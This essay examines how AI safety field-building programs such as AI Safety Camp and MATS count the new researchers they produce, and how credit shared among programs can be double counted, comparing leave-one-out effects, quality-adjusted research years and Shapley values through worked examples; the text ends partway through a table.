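Arb surveyed former participants and looked at what they had gone on to do. It estimated that 5% to 10% of participants were *net-new* researchers, meaning people who became AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field. This excludes anyone who would have joined anyway, even if the camp got them there a year sooner or made them better at the work. The net-new share is an estimate of the camp's leave-one-out effect.

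*This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024), the organizers' appeal for funding, announced the result and gave a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. In the discussion that followed, Linsefors explained that she took a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, assumed about 100 participants besides the project leads, and applied Arb's rate of 5% to 10%.

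| Yearly budget | Share who are net-new | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The published range comes from the two middle rows, which pair the cheap camp with the low success rate and the expensive camp with the high one. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000, a tenfold uncertainty that the figure most people saw doesn't show. The pairings would make sense if spending more made the camp better, and it may, since most of the extra money was for participants' stipends. But the budgets were proposals for future camps and the success rate came from past ones, so nobody had observed either pairing.

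The numbers are also small. The camp had 251 participants in its first eight editions, and at Arb's rate, 13 to 25 of them would have been net-new. In a camp of 100, the bottom and top of Arb's range differ by five people.

### Who comes to the camp

Arb cautioned that the camp draws people who are already interested in the field. Applicants have already heard of AI safety and are willing to spend three months of evenings on it, so some of them would surely have entered the field without the camp.

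Erik Leklem, a 2026 participant, shows how hard such people are to classify. He wrote under AI Safety Camp's latest fundraising appeal that the camp had been a big part of "further activating" him to leave a US government career, which already included AI governance, for full-time AI safety work. "Further" suggests that he was already moving in that direction. Whether he is net-new depends on whether he would have made the move without the camp, and on whether his AI governance work in government was already AI safety work.

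Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo, is a clearer case. He attended in spring 2022, thinks there is a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the camp, and says MATS could not have replaced it for him. He gave the camp €5,000, which is some evidence that he meant it, though grateful alumni are also more likely than others to answer a survey. He also thought Arb had missed things, because his team's follow-up grant wasn't in the records until he pointed it out. The figures could therefore be too low as well as too high.

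Arb had some ties to the camp. Remmelt Ellen, Linsefors's co-organizer, wrote that the main evaluator had no connection with the camp, but that a colleague at Arb had taken part in early editions. He advised readers to read the report with some skepticism. The camp also lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations there, so it claims some credit for Arb's existence.

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa objected to measuring the number of researchers. Because a few people produce most of the valuable research, he would rather have measured the total research that alumni produce. Linsefors agreed that this matters and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how successful they would have been without it. She had asked Arb to interview them for a second report.

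A count of researchers also leaves out people the camp helped by showing them that research didn't suit them. One alumnus reported that the camp helped them discover that policy research wasn't right for them, while their research partner became a professional researcher. Under Arb's method, the camp can get credit for the partner but not for the alumnus, who might otherwise have spent a year finding this out.

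### One alumnus, three programs

One commenter took AI Safety Camp and an online alignment course at the same time, then did MATS twice, and then became an independent researcher. Under Arb's definition, the camp can count this person as one researcher if they would not have joined the field without it, and as none otherwise. The course and MATS could each apply the same definition. The table shows the credit each program would get under four assumptions about this career.

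| What the career depended on | Camp | Course | MATS | Sum of claims | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three programs were necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Either the camp or the course was enough, but MATS was necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of the three was enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The person would have joined the field anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row matches Ruth's case when all her steps were indispensable, and the third matches her case when all of them were replaceable. The total in the second row is right only because MATS gets all the credit. A funder who sees only the programs' claims can't tell the last two rows apart, even though the programs made the whole difference in one and none in the other.

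The order of attendance doesn't settle how to assign credit either, because the camp and the course ran at the same time. MATS could even count this one person as two researchers if it assessed each cohort separately and both rounds were necessary.

Arb's method can also understate the cost of training a researcher. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS costs about $50,000 per person, including stipends, so two rounds of MATS would cost about $100,000. If this researcher needed the camp and both rounds of MATS, their training cost more than $100,000, but Arb's method would count them as a whole new researcher and include only the camp's costs.

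This matters to anyone deciding whether to enlarge the camp. If its alumni usually need MATS as well, producing each additional researcher also means paying for a place at MATS. If MATS has no spare places, the camp's alumnus may displace another applicant who would also have become a researcher. The camp would then have a new researcher to report, although the total number in the field would not have changed.

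### Why the camp and MATS are hard to compare

Marius Hobbhahn, who attended both programs, wrote that MATS had affected him more, but that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper. Another reader multiplied Arb's figure by 50 and got $600,000 to $1.5 million per new researcher from MATS. Linsefors replied that Hobbhahn must have meant the cost per participant. The multiplication is valid only if the same share of participants were net-new at both programs, and nobody has measured that share at MATS.

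MATS costs $50,000 per fellow, so it could not produce a net-new researcher for less than that, even if every fellow would otherwise have left the field. The camp's published range tops out at $30,000. MATS therefore looks more expensive than the camp on Arb's measure whatever its effect, partly because the measure doesn't count acceleration, which Kidd considers the main aim of MATS.

Linsefors rejects the comparison for another reason. In her account, MATS looks for the best people and gives them the best mentors, while the camp gives as many people as possible a chance to try the work. The camp's project leads are often unknown researchers who want extra help, so it uses few of the established mentors MATS depends on. She adds that some participants later get into MATS, and takes this as proof that the camp supports people MATS doesn't yet recognize. That may be true, but some of them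 would probably have got into MATS a year later without the camp. A clear-cut case would be someone MATS rejected and later accepted because of their work at the camp.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* is a review by an independent alignment researcher, which the camp did not commission. In response to it, Ellen endorsed a rough breakdown of what the camp does for participants. About 35% was testing whether the work suited them, 30% was signalling their ability to others, and 15% was the research itself. The signalling, like the resume line that MATS alumni valued, may only affect who gets the next place.

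Hobbhahn said the camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, so the camp can also claim some credit for Apollo. Its 2025 fundraising appeal lists two founders and four jobs at Apollo.

### What the camp has reported since

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, said he felt good about the fund's earlier grants but expected camps after 2021 to be substantially worse because he was unexcited by most of the new project leads. He was uncomfortable judging the later camps by the record of the earlier ones, as he thought Arb had done. Bushnaq looked briefly at the 2024 projects and thought they seemed no worse than his own.

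The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists its projects and reports published papers, grants for further research, and team members who moved into full-time safety work. In its appeal for the eleventh edition, the camp counted 43 jobs and 10 new organizations among alumni of all editions. These are gross claims, and the camp has not published a new estimate of the net-new share with them.

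AI Safety Camp is seeking up to $126,000 for the basic costs of its twelfth edition. If it matched the ninth edition's 130 participants, it would produce 6 to 13 new researchers at Arb's old rate, for roughly $10,000 to $19,000 each. That rate is probably too high for the twelfth edition. The organizers wrote in 2025 that the camp, once the only program training newcomers, was now one of many. With more substitutes, the camp's leave-one-out effect could have fallen even if its teaching is as good as ever.

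### Counting research years instead of people

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, measured programs in a more detailed unit, the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY), in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day research by a scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

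Other research counts for more or less than this. The Center values a professor's hour at 10 times a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's at a tenth. For each participant it calculates

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · c(t) dt

where *s* is the weight for the type of job and *a* is the person's ability. Inside the integral, which runs over 60 years, *h* is the time spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* a discount for research done later, and *c* the chance that the person is still working in AI. The benefit of a program is the expected total with the program minus the expected total without it.

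The Center illustrates this with an imaginary program that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The program leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety, which would count as zero, so it adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. That makes 11.6 QARYs in total, or 58 per million dollars.

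The full model's estimates, in QARYs per million dollars, were 340 for undergraduate researcher stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, 19 for a summer course in machine learning safety, and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive program for high school students. Neither analysis covers AI Safety Camp or MATS.

Unlike Arb's count of people, this unit can include credit for acceleration. The Center values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, so doing the same work a year sooner makes it 25% more valuable. In principle the unit also addresses Kwa's objection, because a very productive researcher can count for more than an average one. But the Center gave the average participant in the student programs an ability between 0.9 and 1.5, since it is hard to tell in advance who will be exceptional.

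These refinements depend on the Center's estimates of how a program affects a participant, which came mostly from asking people to guess. For the professional programs, the Center asked practitioners what participants worked on and how the program might have changed that, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. For one program, a competition to detect trojans (hidden triggers planted in AI models), it assumed that half of the participating scientists' research was already on this topic and that 2% of their research shifted towards it afterwards. This raised the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15 on the Center's scale. The estimated benefit, 26 QARYs, depends heavily on that small guessed shift.

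The Center says this is not a robust way to set such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group. It admits that most of its assumptions came from brief thought, and that the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter. Arb's estimate is cruder, but it at least started from what alumni had actually done.

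### Whether two programs' research years add up

The Center assessed each program separately and warned that its models might miss interactions between programs. It estimated that its student group produces 50 QARYs and its stipends 17. A funder can add these to get 67 only if no student benefits from both programs, or if each program does as much for students in both as it would have done alone.

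Suppose a student has no chance of becoming a safety scientist without either program, a 2% chance with one of them, and a 3% chance with both. Over 58 years, ignoring the discounts, the two programs together are worth 1.74 QARYs. If assessors of each program imagine a student who attends no other program, each program gets 1.16, and the sum of 2.32 is a third too high. If they imagine a student who is already attending the other program, each gets 0.58, and the sum of 1.16 is a third too low. Practitioners, like MATS's alumni, could have either student in mind when they guess. The right total requires one estimate for a student who attends neither program and another for a student who attends both.

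The error may be smaller for the professional programs, where the effects on each person are tiny. If a workshop and a social event each have an independent 1% chance of changing someone's research topic, attending both gives a 1.99% chance, which is almost the sum. But if the same receptive 1% of researchers would respond to either event, only 1% change topic even when everyone attends both, and adding the two effects doubles the true figure. The Center's workshop and social both took place at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so some people probably went to both. The Center avoided counting anyone twice within the workshop by separating those who submitted papers from those who only attended, but it made no such correction between the workshop and the social.

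## The dispute over counting one person three times

People who ran charities were arguing about this problem on the EA Forum in 2018, five years before the Center for AI Safety published its estimates. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Most of their examples concern donors, but the reasoning also applies to researchers.

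### One donor and four charities

*Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey Savoie, 2018) describes a donor who first hears of effective altruism from Charity Science, the nonprofit where Savoie worked. The donor reads blog posts by Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, which both ask people to pledge part of their income to charity, and signs both pledges. They then give $1,000 to GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. If each of the four organizations spent $500 on this person, each can report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

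Savoie thought the same thing happened when people started new organizations. Both founders of the charity Fortify Health believed it would not exist without Charity Science's support, so Charity Science could claim full credit for it. The founders and the early donors could too, much as MATS and its donors could each claim full credit for Apollo. He stressed that this can happen even when everyone is trying to be honest.

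The donor example mixes two mistakes. Two charities asked this person for a pledge, and one request may have been enough. If so, neither charity made the difference, and each was wrong to claim the $1,000. But if the donor needed all four steps, all four claims are correct and the only error is adding them up to $4,000. Better surveys could correct the first mistake but not the second.

Savoie's main analogy has a similar problem. He retold a story from the book *Epic Measures* about the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate teams estimated deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the estimates for the four biggest killers in one poor country and got more than 100% of all deaths there. Somebody must have miscounted, because death statistics normally list each death under a single cause. No such rule exists for careers, so three programs can claim the same researcher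 without any of them miscounting.

Savoie proposed that organizations publish how they calculate their impact, that they agree on a common method, and that outsiders do the analysis. He considered outside analysis the real solution and the hardest to do well. Giving What We Can has since taken a step towards a common method with *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, 2025), which gives similar charities a framework for estimating how much they raise per dollar. This should make their figures easier to compare, but it won't make them sum to the amount donated, because four charities that all correctly measure their leave-one-out effect on Savoie's donor could still report $4,000 between them.

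### How every claim can be true

A reply titled "The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert" appeared on the forum the next day. The EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* page lists the reply's author only as a deleted account.

The author imagined four organizations that are all necessary for a project with benefit *x*. If any one of them had not acted, the whole benefit would have been lost, so each has a counterfactual impact of *x*. If none had acted, the loss would still have been *x*, so their combined impact is *x*, not 4*x*. This seems paradoxical only if one assumes that individual impacts must add up to the collective impact, an assumption the author argued is false.

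A comment under Savoie's post gives a shorter version of the argument against adding these impacts together. In its example, Darren is the only member of Giving What We Can, and he gives $1 million over his life because of it. Darren's impact is the difference between the actual world and one where he doesn't exist but Giving What We Can does. Giving What We Can's impact is the difference between the actual world and one where it doesn't exist and Darren does, but gives nothing. Each difference is $1 million. Adding them would make sense only if a single comparison could cover both, which would require a world where Darren doesn't exist and also lives as he would have without Giving What We Can.

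The author also warned against assuming that everyone else would carry on as before. If a bootcamp closed, a fellowship might add some weeks of coding practice to its program, or the bootcamp's funder might give the money to a rival. A leave-one-out effect has to include these reactions, which often make it smaller. They can also make it larger, for example if the bootcamp's success had persuaded other donors to move money into training from something less useful.

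None of this refutes Savoie's worry about the $2,000. Another commenter restated it with two donors, Anna and Bob, who have $600 each. Anna can give hers to a malaria charity or to The Life You Can Save, and Bob can give his to the malaria charity or to Giving What We Can. Casey will give the malaria charity $1,000, but only if both outreach groups reach her. Anna expects Bob to fund Giving What We Can, so she compares Casey's $1,000 with her own $600 and funds The Life You Can Save. Bob reasons the same way. The malaria charity gets $1,000 instead of the $1,200 it would have received if they had both given to it directly.

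Anna and Bob each measured their own impact correctly, given what the other was doing, but still made a choice they would both regret. The critic accepted this. He said he had probably misread Savoie as mainly accusing organizations of misstating their impact, and he agreed wholeheartedly about the need to coordinate. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about how to describe the problem.

### The same argument with training programs

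Suppose a researcher has a 0.3 chance of a career in AI safety with no training program and a 0.8 chance after a reading group, a bootcamp and a fellowship. Together, the three programs add 0.5 careers. The programs' own claims can total more or less than that, as in Ruth's case.

If all three programs are necessary, each leave-one-out effect is 0.5, and the three add up to 1.5 careers. If any one program is enough on its own, each leave-one-out effect is 0, and the three add up to 0.

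If a safety career is worth $100,000, the joint effect is worth $50,000. The table shows what happens as the researcher attends more programs, assuming each costs $20,000 per participant.

| Programs attended | Total cost | Gain if all three are necessary | Net | Gain if any one is enough | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $20,000 | $0 | −$20,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
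| Two | $40,000 | $0 | −$40,000 | $50,000 | +$10,000 |
| Three | $60,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

If all three programs are necessary and each has its own funder, each funder will spend $20,000 on its program because that produces $50,000. Together they spend $60,000 and get $50,000. No funder can fix this alone, because withdrawing would save $20,000 and lose $50,000, so they would have to agree to stop together.

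But if two funders have already paid and can't get their money back, the third should pay too, because that cuts the total loss from $40,000 to $10,000. A funder who credited the last program with only a third of the result, about $16,700, because that seemed fairer, would turn it down and be $30,000 worse off. The critic's position is right for the third funder, who is asking only what one more program would change.

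If any one program is enough, the mistake is reversed. An evaluator who assesses each program while the other two are running finds that it adds nothing. If all three funders act on that finding, they save $60,000 and lose a result worth $50,000, which is slightly better than funding all three programs. Keeping one program would be much better, with a net gain of $30,000, but the funders could not learn this from the three evaluations.

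Funders can reach the same bad result before a program opens. In *The value of coordination* (2016), 80,000 Hours noted that many large donors want to give only to charities that would not otherwise get the money. When many donors do this, each expects someone else to pay, and nobody does. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, so it has a stake in how people count career changes.

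Funders often can't tell whether the other programs will go ahead. One commenter under Savoie's post considered a case where GiveWell spends $6 on research, The Life You Can Save spends $6 promoting it, and the two together raise $10. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor should pay for the promotion. If GiveWell will do the research only when someone else will promote it, the donor should fund neither. A donor large enough to pay for both should compare the total cost of $12 with the $10 raised.

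Another commenter replied that the middle case depends on where GiveWell's $6 comes from. The same is true of training. If the fellowship raises its $20,000 from someone who would otherwise have spent it on nothing useful, the field has lost little. If the money would have paid for safety research, the full $20,000 should be counted as a cost.

### "We would never give 100%"

Someone who evaluated impact at 80,000 Hours, almost certainly its co-founder Benjamin Todd, objected that cases like Savoie's are rare. He wrote that 80,000 Hours would never give 100% of the credit to each group involved. Without Charity Science, he argued, the founders of Fortify Health might have had a similar idea anyway, received help from another group, or done something else just as useful. 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have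 made the change eventually and that its advice brought this forward by six months to four years. It also sometimes subtracted other groups' costs. He thought all this made it hard for the total credit to exceed 100% in practice.

He is right that few organizations are strictly necessary, and AI safety has more programs to choose from than it had in 2018. But the programs' combined credit should be limited to their joint effect, not to 100% of the outcome. In the invented case above, three programs that each claimed 30% of the career would together claim 0.9 careers, which is under one career but 80% more than the 0.5 they jointly caused. The joint effect is often much less than the whole outcome, particularly for keen applicants who were already heading for the field.

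Even a total that matches the joint effect can be misleading. Suppose three researchers each have the same chances as before, 0.3 with no program and 0.8 with all three. The first needs all three programs, while any one would be enough for each of the others. The leave-one-out effects add up to 1.5 careers for the first researcher and zero for each of the others. The joint effect is 0.5 careers per researcher, or 1.5 in total. The totals match only because the leave-one-out sum is three times too high for the first researcher and omits the effect on the other two. A funder who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect that two of the three researchers had attended more programs than they needed.

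One commenter had worked at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and wanted to drop credit altogether. Founders Pledge had asked policy organizations how much credit they deserved for a change in the law, and got answers such as 40%. The commenter could not tell what that meant. Asking when the change would have happened without the organization worked better, though it was hard to answer. MATS asks about publications in a similar way. This approach gives each program a clearer estimate of its own effect, but as the example of the missed MATS deadline showed, the months saved by each program don't always add up to the total either.

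### Why Giving What We Can counts donations in full

Giving What We Can knows about the objection but still counts the whole donation. For example, it counts as its own impact all the donations of someone who would give nothing without Giving What We Can and nothing without GiveWell (Whitfield, 2025, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*). If a donor says that GiveWell changed their giving and the pledge did not, it counts none of that donor's donations. It followed the same rule in its *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023).

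Whitfield puts usefulness ahead of "correct" attribution. He thinks his organization should have an incentive to work with such a donor for the full amount they would give, since GiveWell will continue to exist. If his organization counted only half of that amount, it might neglect people who were well worth its time. Whitfield acknowledges that some readers would prefer the two organizations to claim percentages that add up to 100%.

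This reasoning is sound for Giving What We Can's own staff. How much it could mislead a donor who also funds GiveWell depends on how far the donations exceed the costs. Whitfield's best guess is that Giving What We Can raised $6 for effective charities per $1 it spent in 2023 and 2024. If every one of those donors had also needed a second organization that spent the same amount on them, the two together would have raised $3 per $1. Four more such organizations would reduce that to $1. The estimate in the previous evaluation was $30 per $1, so double counting mattered much less then. On Whitfield's most pessimistic assumptions, Giving What We Can raised $0.90 per $1 in 2023 and 2024, so the pledge lost money even before counting other organizations' costs.

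Giving What We Can does divide credit within its own pledge program, though. Other groups also recruit pledgers for it, and it then supports the pledgers for years with recommendations and a donation platform. Whitfield estimates that an average pledge to give 10% of one's income is worth $15,000 in extra donations. He advises whoever recruits the pledger to claim $10,000 and Giving What We Can to claim $5,000 for the later support. Otherwise, he argues, a funder deciding whether to pay for more recruiting would ignore the cost of the support that makes a pledge pay off. He describes the split as a subjective judgment meant to create good incentives, and says it doesn't remove the overlap with GiveWell.

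AI safety programs could do something similar. A university group that brings a student into the field resembles the recruiter, and the later programs resemble the support. Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp left out the cost of later programs when an alumnus also needed MATS. But the two-thirds share for recruiting is Whitfield's guess about donors, and there is no reason to expect the same share for researchers.

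### Checking the claims person by person

A commenter on the forum once suggested comparing the records of all the organizations that claim credit for people, adding up the impact they had recorded for each person, and checking whether the total was reasonable. The commenter doubted that so many organizations would cooperate and didn't know what total would be reasonable.

The invented careers suggest an answer to the second doubt, which is that a reasonable total is the programs' joint effect. Nobody's records contain that figure, because it requires an estimate of what the person would have done with no programs at all. Without that estimate, the check can still catch some errors. For example, three claims of 0.5 for one researcher add up to 1.5 careers, which is impossible for a single person. The check would miss totals that are too low, since a total of zero is as ambiguous here as it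 was for the AI Safety Camp alumnus.

Another idea in the same discussion was to compare the costs and benefits of the whole movement instead of individual organizations. That would settle the accounting question, but the person who suggested it pointed out that it can't show which parts of the movement work best.

### When a total above 100% does harm

Many funders never add up the programs' claims. Someone deciding whether to fund one program when the others' budgets are settled needs only its leave-one-out effect, even if five other programs could claim credit for the same career. Leave-one-out effects can also fairly compare two bootcamps whose graduates need the same fellowship afterwards, because both bootcamps get credit for what the fellowship contributed.

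Counting the same person for several programs stops being fair when the programs serve different career stages. A fellowship whose graduates go straight into jobs and a reading group whose members need four more programs may each have a leave-one-out effect of one job, meaning one fewer job would be filled without that program. As with AI Safety Camp and MATS, more money for the reading group produces jobs only if the later programs can grow too.

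The result also depends on how much a career is worth. When all three programs in the invented case are necessary, each funder will pay if a career is worth more than $40,000, because half of that covers one program's cost. But the three programs together are worth buying only if a career is worth more than $120,000. Below $40,000 nobody pays, and above $120,000 the funders overestimate what each program contributes but still spend their money well. Between those two values, each funder decides correctly but the group loses money. With five necessary programs at the same price, that range would run from $40,000 to $200,000.

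The danger is greatest when one funder supports several programs and relies on each program's own evaluation, or when several funders each assume that the others will keep paying. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting in April 2024 in *JP Addison's Quick takes*, a thread on the same forum, thought that leave-one-out reasoning is right for someone who knows how everyone else would react. Hardly anyone does, so he thought rough shares of credit could help people avoid crowding into the same project. The Shapley value is a formal way to calculate such shares.

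## Splitting credit with the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. He was studying cooperative games, in which players can gain more together than apart, and wanted to put a number on each player's contribution. To apply the rule, one adds the players one at a time in some order and records how much the total gain rises with each. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of those increases over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

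One of his examples is a market where some players own a right-hand glove and others a left-hand glove. A pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless. With one right glove and two left gloves, the owner of the right glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Removing either left glove still leaves a pair to sell, so each left glove has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Its owner still gets a share under Shapley's rule because that glove completes the pair in one of the six possible orders. Two bootcamps that prepare people for the same fellowship are in a similar position to the left gloves.

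For a program *i*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is program *i*'s share and *n* is the number of programs. The sum Σ runs over every group *S* of programs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of programs in *S*. v(S) is the outcome if only the programs in *S* exist, and S ∪ {i} is the same group with *i* added, so the second bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the programs in *S* come before *i*. With three programs, *i* comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second in a third, after each of the other two equally often.

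This is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, which Neyman (1989) lists in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Efficiency means that the shares sum to the joint effect. Symmetry means that two programs get equal shares if they add the same amount to every group. The null player axiom means that a program gets nothing if it adds nothing to any group. Additivity means that when an outcome has several parts, such as a job and a paper, a program's share of the whole equals the sum of its shares of the parts.

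Every other way of dividing credit breaks at least one of these axioms. Leave-one-out effects break efficiency. Crediting each program with what it added to the ones attended before it breaks symmetry, because two equally useful programs get different amounts depending on which came first. An equal split among all programs breaks only the null player axiom, since it gives credit to a program that did nothing. Neyman also showed that we need to accept the axioms only for the game at hand, the smaller games that remain when some players drop out, and combinations of these games.

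### Three programs, worked through

Suppose a researcher can attend a reading group, a bootcamp and a fellowship. The table gives invented probabilities that the researcher goes on to a safety career after each combination of programs. Each probability has to account for what the researcher would otherwise do with the time, such as studying alone.

| Programs that exist | Chance of a safety career |
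|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Reading group | 0.3 |
| Bootcamp | 0.3 |
| Fellowship | 0.5 |
| Reading group and bootcamp | 0.4 |
| Reading group and fellowship | 0.7 |
| Bootcamp and fellowship | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The joint effect is 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7 careers. The leave-one-out effects are 0.3 for the reading group, 0.2 for the bootcamp and 0.5 for the fellowship. They sum to 1.0, which is 0.3 more than the joint effect.

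To find the reading group's Shapley share, one goes through the six possible orders and notes what it adds in each.

| Order | Chance before the reading group joins | Chance after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group, bootcamp, fellowship | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reading group, fellowship, bootcamp | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bootcamp, reading group, fellowship | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fellowship, reading group, bootcamp | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
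| Bootcamp, fellowship, reading group | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fellowship, bootcamp, reading group | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The last column adds up to 1.1, and dividing by six gives 0.183. The same steps give 0.133 for the bootcamp and 0.383 for the fellowship. Before rounding, the three shares sum to exactly 0.7.

These numbers can be worked out more quickly by separating each program's own effect from the bonuses for combinations. On their own, the programs add 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which makes 0.5, and the other 0.2 comes from combinations. The reading group and the fellowship together add 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and having all three programs adds another 0.1. The Shapley value splits each bonus equally among the programs that produce it. The reading group therefore gets 0.1 for its own effect, half of the first bonus and a third of the second, which is again 0.183. Leave-one-out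 effects credit each program with the whole of every bonus it takes part in, so they sum to 1.0.

### Orders that hardly anyone follows

In half of the six orders, the fellowship comes before the reading group. A few people attend programs in an unusual sequence, but hardly anyone joins a beginners' reading group after a research fellowship, so it seems odd to let those orders influence the credit.

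In 1992, Faigle and Kern extended the rule to games in which some players can join only after others. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory*, a 2019 paper on an unrelated problem, restates their version. A group is allowed only if it includes everyone who has to join before its members. A condition based on *hierarchical strength* replaces the symmetry condition. Hierarchical strength is how often a player joins last among a group's members, counting only the allowed orders. A player with more of it gets more of the bonus that the group produces. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) notes that the new condition is necessary because ordinary symmetry would no longer single out one rule.

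If the only allowed order is reading group, bootcamp, fellowship, the fellowship gets both bonuses because it comes last. The shares become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Looser restrictions give shares in between.

| Allowed orders | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.383 |
| Any in which the fellowship isn't first | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| Any with the reading group before the fellowship | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
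| Only reading group, bootcamp, fellowship | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

A restriction can also help the player it applies to. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) takes the market with one right glove and two left gloves and averages over the four orders in which one particular left glove doesn't come first. This raises each left glove's share from a sixth to a quarter.

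The case for restricting the orders is weaker than it looks, because an order in Shapley's formula is only a device for averaging, and nobody has to attend the programs in that sequence. The orders with the fellowship before the reading group matter only because they include the chance of a career for someone who attends a fellowship but no reading group. Plenty of people do that, having heard about AI safety some other way. Without those orders, the reading group's credit would be only its effect on people who don't attend a fellowship, which is 0.1, although closing it would lower the chance of a career by 0.3.

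If one program is a true prerequisite for another, the table of chances should reflect that. Suppose the fellowship admits only people who have attended both other programs, so that without them it has no effect. The chance is then 0.2 with the fellowship alone, and 0.3 with the fellowship and either one of the others. The ordinary formula gives the reading group and the bootcamp 0.267 each and the fellowship 0.167, because all three programs are needed for a bonus of 0.5. The restricted version still gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so the admissions rule raises the credit of the reading group and the bootcamp only under the ordinary formula. The ordinary formula seems more reasonable here, since a fellowship with no qualified applicants would place nobody.

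### Sempere's case for the rule

In *Shapley values* (2019), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that people in effective altruism should use the Shapley value instead of trying to maximize their counterfactual impact. In his opening example, borrowed from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If both fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project fails without either of them. That is more than 10, so neither wants to leave, and together they do 15 units of good instead of 20. The Shapley value credits each of them with only 7.5 for the joint project, so they choose the separate ones.

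Sempere's example in the other direction is the invention of calculus by both Newton and Leibniz. Neither made a counterfactual difference, since the other would have done it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of half the invention. He also liked that the Shapley value doesn't depend on who comes first. Under a rule that credits the latest contributor, Alice could wait until Bob has paid and then claim all 15 units. A training program could similarly claim credit by admitting only people who are about to be hired. Under Shapley's rule, it would gain nothing from this if attending made no difference to them.

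Another of his examples applies to job placements. An organization has one post, worth 100 units if somebody fills it, and seven equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Sempere credits the organization with 85.71 units and each applicant with 2.38, but those are the figures for six applicants. With seven, the organization gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8, which matches Shapley's own table for one right glove and seven left gloves. The error doesn't affect his point that most of the credit goes to whoever created the post. If several trained people compete for each safety job, a program that reports a placement has done much less than the placement suggests, and the employer and its funders have done more.

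He also wrote, mistakenly, that the null player axiom follows from the other three. The equal split satisfies those three and still gives credit to a program that did nothing, so the null player axiom has to be a separate condition.

### Whether the shares can guide funding

Sempere's boldest claim is that if everyone maximizes their own Shapley value per dollar, they will together do as much good as possible with their money. In his informal proof, each dollar is a separate player, and the projects with the highest value per dollar get funded first.

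The claim fails on the invented careers from the dispute over triple counting, where three programs together produce a gain worth $50,000 and each costs $20,000. The programs have equal shares by symmetry, and the shares must sum to $50,000, so each gets about $16,700 whether all three are necessary or any one is enough. A funder who compares $16,700 with $20,000 turns all three down. That is right if all three are necessary and nobody has paid for anything yet, but if one is enough, the funder misses a net gain of $30,000.

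Cheaper programs don't solve the problem. The table shows what happens if funders support every program whose share exceeds its cost.

| Cost of each program | Programs funded | Net gain if all are necessary | Best possible | Net gain if any one is enough | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
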